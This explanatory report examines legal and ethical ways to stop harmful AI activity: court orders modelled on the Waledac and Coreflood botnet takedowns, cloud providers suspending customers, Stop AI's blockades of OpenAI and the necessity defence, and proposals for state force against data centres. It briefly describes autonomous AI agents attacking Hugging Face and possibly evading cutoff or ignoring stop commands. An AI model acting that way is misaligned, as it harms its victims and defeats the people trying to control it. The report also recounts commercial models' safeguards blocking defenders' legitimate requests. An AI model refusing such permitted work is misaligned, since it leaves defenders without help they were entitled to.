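A victim that needs to act outside its own network can ask a judge to authorise the technical work. Microsoft did this in February 2010 against Waledac, a botnet, or network of infected computers, that criminals controlled remotely and used to send huge quantities of spam. Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia, and the judge ordered the company that runs the .com registry to disable 277 .com addresses. She issued the order before the defendants could reply, because a warning would have let them move. The order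 cut many infected machines off from their controllers without Microsoft entering those machines, but it did not remove the infection.

In April 2011 the US government went further with Coreflood, a malicious program that stole passwords and banking details. A federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the criminals' control servers with substitutes run by a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a substitute server, the server sent a command that stopped the program. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, so the servers had to keep sending the command. Owners could opt out, and the FBI asked for their written consent to delete the program.

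Acting under a court order is a sensible compromise because a judge reads the evidence first, the order limits what the technicians may touch, and someone is accountable for mistakes. The government's approach to Coreflood also required more consent for more intrusive steps, since a command to stop is easier to reverse than a deletion.

A judge who hears only one side can still be misled about the consequences. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained an order over 23 internet addresses belonging to No-IP, a legitimate company, because criminals were abusing the company's free service. Microsoft planned to filter out the bad traffic, but its systems could not handle the load and millions of legitimate users lost service. Microsoft soon returned the addresses and settled. An order against an AI agent should therefore require the claimant to contact the hosting company first, unless that company is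 itself a suspect.

Court orders designed for botnets will not always work well against AI agents. Waledac depended on fixed addresses, whereas the agents in July worked through public services that many other people use. A judge would have had to single out the agents' accounts, and the agents could have opened more. The stop command worked on Coreflood because its makers had built it in. An AI agent may ignore such a command, so a court would do better to order the developer to stop answering the agent's requests, once someone has identified the developer.

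Preparation also took far longer than the attack on Hugging Face, because investigators studied both botnets for months before they went to court. Even if a judge were on call, investigators would first have to identify which account to close.

### When a provider cuts off a customer

Hugging Face could also have asked Modal, which hosted the attacking machine, to switch it off. A cloud provider controls its own computers, so it needs no exception to the hacking laws, and it can often suspend one customer without affecting the others. Modal could presumably have closed the exposed application within minutes of a convincing call. The agents would then have lost the machine they were working from without anyone breaking into it, though they would still have been running at OpenAI.

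Cloud companies' standard terms typically let them suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use of the service threatens security, harms others or breaks the acceptable-use rules. Companies that sell access to models have similar clauses. Customers agree to this power in advance, and it already covers most commercial AI agents.

The customer has much weaker protection than a company under a regulator's order. It can appeal to the provider, which judges its own decision, or sue for breach of a contract that the provider wrote. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its hosting, saying that Parler was failing to remove violent content. Parler sued and asked for an injunction, but a federal judge refused it 11 days after the suspension, largely because the contract seemed to allow Amazon to act immediately. Parler was offline for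 about a month.

Even a customer who wins may recover little, because standard terms often cap the provider's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the past year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to give specific reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms, but only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, must also run a complaints system. The hospital is in a worse position because it has a contract with the vendor but not with the cloud company or the model's developer, so it may lose its ordering agent and have no one to appeal to.

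A provider that sees an agent attacking someone should not have to wait for a hearing before acting. It could suspend the single account or process involved, preserve the logs and give its reasons within a few hours. A staff member who did not make the decision could review it the next day. An independent reviewer should examine any longer suspension of a customer that runs essential services, and the contract should also let the customer's users, such as hospitals, request that review.

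Cutting off access to AI models can hinder the people trying to stop an attack. Hugging Face submitted the agents' commands to commercial AI models to understand what the agents had done, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead. OpenAI has since given the company access to its programme for trusted security users. Providers should verify hospitals, utilities and other likely victims for such access in advance, because they will not have time to apply during an attack.

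## Blockades, sabotage and violence against AI developers

Lawful self-help usually responds to a danger that is already under way. The activists who blocked OpenAI's doors in 2024 and 2025 wanted to prevent the company from building a future system that they believed could kill everyone. They broke the law because they thought nobody with the authority to stop the company would do so.

### The blockades at OpenAI

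Stop AI is a small group from the San Francisco area that demands a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a notice about a court date, the group listed three early blockades from September and October 2024. Members blocked the entrance to one OpenAI building twice and the road in front of another once.

The blockade that led to a conviction took place on 22 February 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* describes how protesters chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away, and cited them when they refused to move.

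One of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. In 2026 a jury convicted her of four misdemeanours: trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer said the judge dismissed, on free speech grounds, the charge of interfering with a business, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her supporters called it the first imprisonment linked to a protest against AI.

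Kaufmyn planned to argue necessity, and her lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the danger. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that the court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, did testify for her. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who supports her, says in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* that the jury rejected her necessity defence. If he is right, the judge let the jurors consider it, which is unusual in a protest case. The prosecutor's announcement does not mention the defence. Juries give no reasons and set no precedent, so the verdict is a poor guide to how a court would rule in another protester's case.

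Police later arrested Guido Reichstadter, another Stop AI defendant, for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI. *Student Activists Arrested After 'Occupying' Entrance to DC Office for AI Lobbyists* (LaChance, 2026) reports that police arrested student activists at the entrance to an AI lobbying office in Washington in August 2026.

### Threats, attacks and what the campaign groups say

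Stop AI describes itself as nonviolent, and its interim leader, Matthew Hall, repeated this outside a court hearing in November 2025 (KALW (2025)). That month the group announced that co-founder Sam Kirchner had renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reports that OpenAI locked down its offices on 21 November after threats that the authorities linked to him. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest that day for missing a hearing. He disappeared, and his former colleagues had still not seen him when Kaufmyn's trial began. None of this proves that he intended to hurt anyone.

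On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco, which set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's offices soon afterwards. Federal prosecutors charged him and alleged that he was carrying a document about the danger AI posed to humanity. A few days earlier, someone had fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers".

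PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models, condemned the attack on Altman's home. It permits only lawful protest, unlike Stop AI, whose members are willing to be arrested. Krueger has urged people to take nonviolent direct action, but in the same speech he said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". People generally believe they may use force against someone who is pointing a gun at them, so a listener could accept the comparison and ignore the call for nonviolence. Campaigners who fear extinction cannot avoid saying so, but they can explain why that fear does not justify an attack, which is more useful than just declaring themselves peaceful.

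### What the necessity defence requires

Stop AI claims more than a moral right to block doors. A statement in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* refers to a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat. The necessity defence does excuse some crimes, but its conditions are strict. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, a model instruction for juries in federal trials in the western United States, requires a defendant to prove that, more probably than not:

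1. She faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one.
2. She reasonably acted to prevent imminent harm.
3. She reasonably expected her conduct to prevent that harm.
4. She had no reasonable legal alternative.

The judge can keep the defence from the jury unless the defendant's evidence, read as favourably to her as possible, supports every element. California courts, which tried Kaufmyn, apply a similar test. They also ask whether the defendant acted in good faith and whether she substantially contributed to the emergency.

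Suppose an AI-controlled pump is giving a hospital patient far too much insulin. No nurse is within reach, so a visitor breaks open a locked cabinet and cuts the pump's power. The visitor's legal defense would probably succeed, and comparing this case with a blockade helps to show where the blockade falls short.

| Element | The visitor and the pump | The blockade of OpenAI's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
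| Lesser evil | A broken lock against a patient's life | A blocked door against human extinction, if the danger is real |
| Imminent harm | The patient could die within minutes | A future system might cause a catastrophe at an unknown date |
| Reasonable expectation of preventing it | The pump stops when it loses power | The models run on servers elsewhere, and competitors carry on |
| No legal alternative | Nobody else can act in time | The protesters could campaign, lobby or move to the sidewalk |

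The blockade does best on the first element. If the protesters are right about the danger, a morning's obstruction is trivial beside it.

Imminence is a harder question, because an activist could reply that the last chance to prevent a catastrophe may come years before it, and that a court that requires the danger to be minutes away would excuse people only when they could no longer help. This is a good argument for legislation, because a legislature can act on a distant danger after hearing from people who doubt it. It is a weaker argument for a defence to a criminal charge, because when the danger is distant there is still time to persuade someone with lawful authority.

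In *People v. Hsiung* (2026), the California Court of Appeal held that Wayne Hsiung could not rely on necessity to defend his part in organising mass entries to poultry farms in 2018 and 2019. The entries were meant to document and remove animals that he believed were suffering. He had complained to the authorities, who took no action, and had obtained legal opinions that the entries were justified. But he and his colleagues had prepared well in advance and timed the entries around a conference, which the judges considered incompatible with an unforeseen emergency. He also had not tried a statutory procedure under which a magistrate who receives a sworn complaint must issue a warrant to search for animal cruelty. Protesters who announce a blockade and invite reporters would have the same difficulty showing that the danger was imminent.

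But the court reversed two of Hsiung's convictions, for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Both required a specific criminal intent, and the judges held that the jury should have heard that he honestly but wrongly believed necessity made his conduct lawful. They upheld his conviction for refusing to leave. One of Kaufmyn's convictions was under the same subsection on interference with a business, so a sincere mistake about the law could matter in a case like hers.

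California's attorney general objects that the ruling "makes a defendant's own moral code a defense" to such crimes. Roemer (2026) reports in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* that both sides have asked the state's Supreme Court to review the case. The objection has some force, because few activists will be able to distinguish their moral convictions from their beliefs about the law. But the ruling does not excuse ordinary trespass, and a jury can still find that the defendant knew she was breaking the law.

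### Why courts rarely accept necessity for protest

The judges in Hsiung's case relied on a long line of similar cases, including *United States v. Schoon* (1991). In *Schoon*, about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, where they chanted, splashed fake blood and obstructed the staff to protest against American spending in El Salvador. The federal appeals court for the western states held that necessity never excuses indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law other than the one being protested. It gave three reasons. A lawful government policy is not a harm that a court can weigh against a crime. Obstructing a tax office would not end the spending, because someone else would still have to decide to end it. And Congress could always change the policy, so the protesters had a legal alternative.

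The second and third reasons apply fairly well to the blockade at OpenAI. The first fits less well, because Congress never voted for OpenAI's plans, although it has not prohibited them. *Schoon* is a federal ruling and does not bind California's courts. Its third reason also seems too broad, because a petition to Congress is no alternative for a person who has an hour to prevent a death. But nobody outside OpenAI's doors in February 2025 had evidence that a catastrophe was an hour away.

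In the English case *R v Jones* (2006), several defendants who had tried to disrupt military bases before the invasion of Iraq relied on a statute that allows reasonable force to prevent a crime. They argued that they were trying to prevent aggression, the waging of an unlawful war. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the statute covers only crimes under domestic law, and that aggression was a crime only under international law. A British activist who damaged a data centre would face the same obstacle, since no British statute makes it a crime to build a dangerous model.

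One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, discussed protest more generally. He wrote that a court must judge whether force was reasonable in the context of a functioning state, where people can take disputes about law to judges and disputes about policy to voters. A person who fails to persuade them may not normally enforce her view herself. He also described what he thought was an honourable British convention on civil disobedience. Under this convention, protesters behave with a sense of proportion and accept the penalty, and the police, prosecutors and judges show restraint and take account of the protesters' conscientious motives.

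Kaufmyn's case roughly followed that convention across the Atlantic. She could have received up to a year in jail but received seven days, and she had said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) condemns her imprisonment and calls for the protection of peaceful protest. A fine would arguably have been enough, but the sentence was mild for someone who had refused an offer to protest a few feet away.

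Courts are also cautious because people invoke necessity for opposing causes. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), the California Court of Appeal refused the defense to people who had committed crimes while demonstrating at an abortion clinic. Many such protesters believe they are preventing killings, and they are as sincere as anyone in Stop AI. If sincerity and a large enough estimate of the harm were sufficient, judges would have to excuse both groups. Judges instead consider what the legislature has already permitted, which keeps them from choosing between causes but offers little to people who think the legislature has missed a mortal danger.

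### Whether a large enough danger outweighs the law

An unlawful act may be morally justified even if it has no legal defence. Most people would trespass to save a drowning child, and would think badly of anyone who refused to. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, and even a tiny reduction in that risk would far outweigh a broken lock or a wrecked server. If the government knows about the danger and does nothing, obeying the law seems to protect only the people creating the danger. This is the most powerful argument for unlawful action, and it does not depend on hatred of anyone.

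The argument depends on several premises that are clearly true of the drowning child but much less clearly true of AI. The child is visibly in trouble, whereas well-informed people disagree enormously about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The concern is serious. NDTV reports that more than 1,000 researchers at leading laboratories signed a letter warning that AI could advance faster than their ability to understand or control it. But a warning about the whole field does not show that a particular office or data centre is about to cause a disaster.

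An activist need not be certain of the danger, as the 10 per cent figure shows, but she does need good grounds to believe that her act would reduce it. Suppose an act has a 45 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million, and a 55 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount through a backlash. On these invented figures, the expected result is 800 additional deaths. A larger catastrophe would make this act worse, because high stakes multiply the harm of a mistake as well as the benefit of success. Enormous stakes therefore don't support an act until someone has shown that it would help.

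That is hard to show for force. The blockade of February 2025 took place on a Saturday, and OpenAI's models kept running. An attack on an executive or a building would leave the company's software, most of its staff and its competitors in place. It would also give developers a good reason to become more secretive and let them describe every critic as a potential accomplice. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and counted 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones as successes, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Those campaigns mostly sought to remove governments or foreign occupiers, and harder struggles may be more likely to turn violent, so the figures do not apply directly to an AI company. However, they do not support the common assumption that violence works when persuasion fails.

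The claim that the state has failed to act has also weakened since the June 2026 order against Anthropic and the proposals in Congress and Parliament for shutdown powers. Activists can fairly answer that none of those proposals has become law, and that lawful protest has often achieved nothing. Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding a meeting with its chief executive, and received no reply. But the failure of lawful means so far does not show that none exist. Kaufmyn herself now wants to concentrate on San Francisco's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

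People who break the law for a good cause also tend to underestimate the danger they create, as happened at two protests that were meant to be peaceful. At one of the farms in the *Hsiung* case, activists had attached themselves to a processing line, which unexpectedly began to move. Workers stopped it before anyone was seriously hurt. In the English case *R v Baldwin* (2023), a judge rejected climate protesters' claim that they had managed the risks of going onto the track at a Formula One race. The judge told them they had been "kidding yourselves, pretending an expertise you did not have".

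People who publicly defend the argument for sabotage or violence cannot choose who acts on it. The argument sets no upper limit on what the risk can justify, so a person who puts the risk at 90 per cent will feel entitled to do more than someone who puts it at 10. The unilateralist's curse is especially strong here because conspirators rarely show their reasoning to anyone who might disagree.

These premises leave some room for an open sit-in, which can do good by drawing attention to a danger even if it stops no work. Sabotage and attacks on people depend on physically stopping the work, and the argument is weakest on that point.

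### Open disobedience, sabotage and attacks on people

Civil disobedience is the mildest of these, and the philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually intended to change a law or government policy. Protesters act openly and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they remain loyal to the legal system as a whole. Rawls thought civil disobedience could be justified in a nearly just society if the injustice was substantial and clear, if ordinary political appeals had failed, and if everyone with an equally good claim could do the same without respect for law breaking down.

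Kaufmyn's protest meets much of the definition of civil disobedience. She acted in public, hurt nobody, waited for the police and went to jail. Chaining a door fits less well, because Rawls regarded civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and a chain is meant to keep people out whether or not they are persuaded. A sit-in that left a path to the door would have been closer to his model.

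His first condition is harder to meet. Rawls had in mind violations such as denying a minority the vote, which a fair-minded citizen can recognise once someone points them out, whereas the dispute over AI is largely about a prediction. Activists could say the injustice is already clear because companies are imposing a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. Krueger makes this point with the gun comparison, and it is the best case for regarding the blockades as civil disobedience in Rawls's sense. But car makers and power stations also impose some risk of death without individual consent, so the argument depends on the size of the risk, which is disputed.

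Courts and philosophers can respect such a protest without excusing it. Hsiung's judges quoted an earlier decision about a trespass at a missile factory. The court in that case mentioned the Boston Tea Party and the Underground Railroad, and held that a judgement that such acts were necessary "can only be made from a distance, and then not with legal precision". Until then, those who break the law must bear the consequences and hope that historians will judge them favourably.

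Sabotage, the deliberate destruction or disabling of property, lacks most of what Rawls valued. The saboteur normally works in secret and tries to escape punishment, so others cannot question his reasons. Andreas Malm nevertheless argued in a 2021 book on the climate movement that activists may destroy the equipment behind a lethal harm if they take care not to injure anyone. Destroying a machine is plainly better than harming a person, but the two are hard to separate at a data centre. A regulator who orders a shutdown can ask which other services share the building and which patients depend on them that night, while an outsider has no way to know.

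Attacks on people have no comparable defence. The rescuer of the drowning child harms nobody, and someone who acts in self-defence uses force against a person who is attacking at that moment. An AI researcher at home with her family is attacking no one. Whoever harms her punishes her, without a hearing, for a disaster that has only been forecast and that her colleagues could cause without her. The harm cannot be undone if the attacker turns out to be mistaken, and inflicting it would be wrong even if the forecast were sound.

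### When states use force against AI projects

Some of the people most worried about AI reject violence by individuals but would allow governments to use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Under his proposal, governments would track sales of advanced chips and enforce the ban against every country. If governments had intelligence that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of processors, he wrote, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of war.

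Many readers took this as a call to violence. Yudkowsky answered that he meant force used by states under a known rule, which anyone can avoid by obeying the rule, and that he opposed attacks by individuals. He also argued that such attacks would not work, because only an international agreement could stop every developer. The distinction between state force and individual attacks is sound as far as it goes, since all law ultimately rests on force, and supporting a tax does not mean supporting the robbery of people who fail to pay it.

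Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different use of state force in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any country's attempt to gain overwhelming superiority through AI, first through espionage and covert interference and, if those fail, through open cyberattacks or physical strikes. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* classes their proposal as a deterrence plan combined with efforts to keep chips and stolen models away from rogue actors.

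| | Yudkowsky's treaty | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments that have agreed on a ban | Each rival state for itself |
| Trigger | A training project that exceeds the agreed limit | A project that a rival considers destabilising |
| Purpose of the threat | To enforce a ban on everyone | To deter any one state from racing ahead |
| Main danger | War with a state that never agreed | Misjudgement and retaliation |

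Supporters of the second plan can argue that it describes what rival powers would do anyway, and that a predictable threat is safer than a surprise. But a dangerous training run, unlike a nuclear explosion, may look much like an ordinary one from outside. A state might sabotage a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one spread across several sites. The victim of any sabotage would then have to decide, perhaps within hours, who was responsible and how to respond.

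Having governments carry out either plan would not by itself make it legitimate. In July 1985 French intelligence agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship Greenpeace was using to protest against nuclear tests, in Auckland harbour, and a photographer drowned. The agents were acting on their government's orders, which made it possible to identify who was responsible, but a New Zealand court still sent two of them to prison for manslaughter.

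The United Nations Charter prohibits force between states except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. A treaty could authorise its members to act against one another within the Charter's limits, but it could not bind a country that had never joined, and Yudkowsky's airstrike is meant for such a country. The strike would therefore need the Council's approval, which any of its five permanent members could veto.

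The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Osirak, a nearly completed nuclear reactor in Iraq, in June 1981. Israel believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that it had pushed Iraq into a larger and more determined secret weapons programme. A government whose data centre had been destroyed might likewise rebuild underground, take less care over safety and admit no foreign visitors.

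Unlike activists, officials can compare intelligence from several sources, warn the other government, begin with a demand or a sanction, and be held accountable afterwards. Those steps might justify a state's use of force, and a state that skips them differs from a lone saboteur mainly in having better equipment. Covert sabotage under the second plan would skip most of them, since each government would judge its rival's project in secret.

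A treaty with inspections would make force less likely to be needed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper by researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, rates periodic inspection of data centres and the tracking of chip shipments as technically ready today, but rates chips that can report their own location as far from ready. Inspectors would give other governments evidence to examine together, and would give an accused country a chance to show that its data centre was harmless before anyone considered destroying it.
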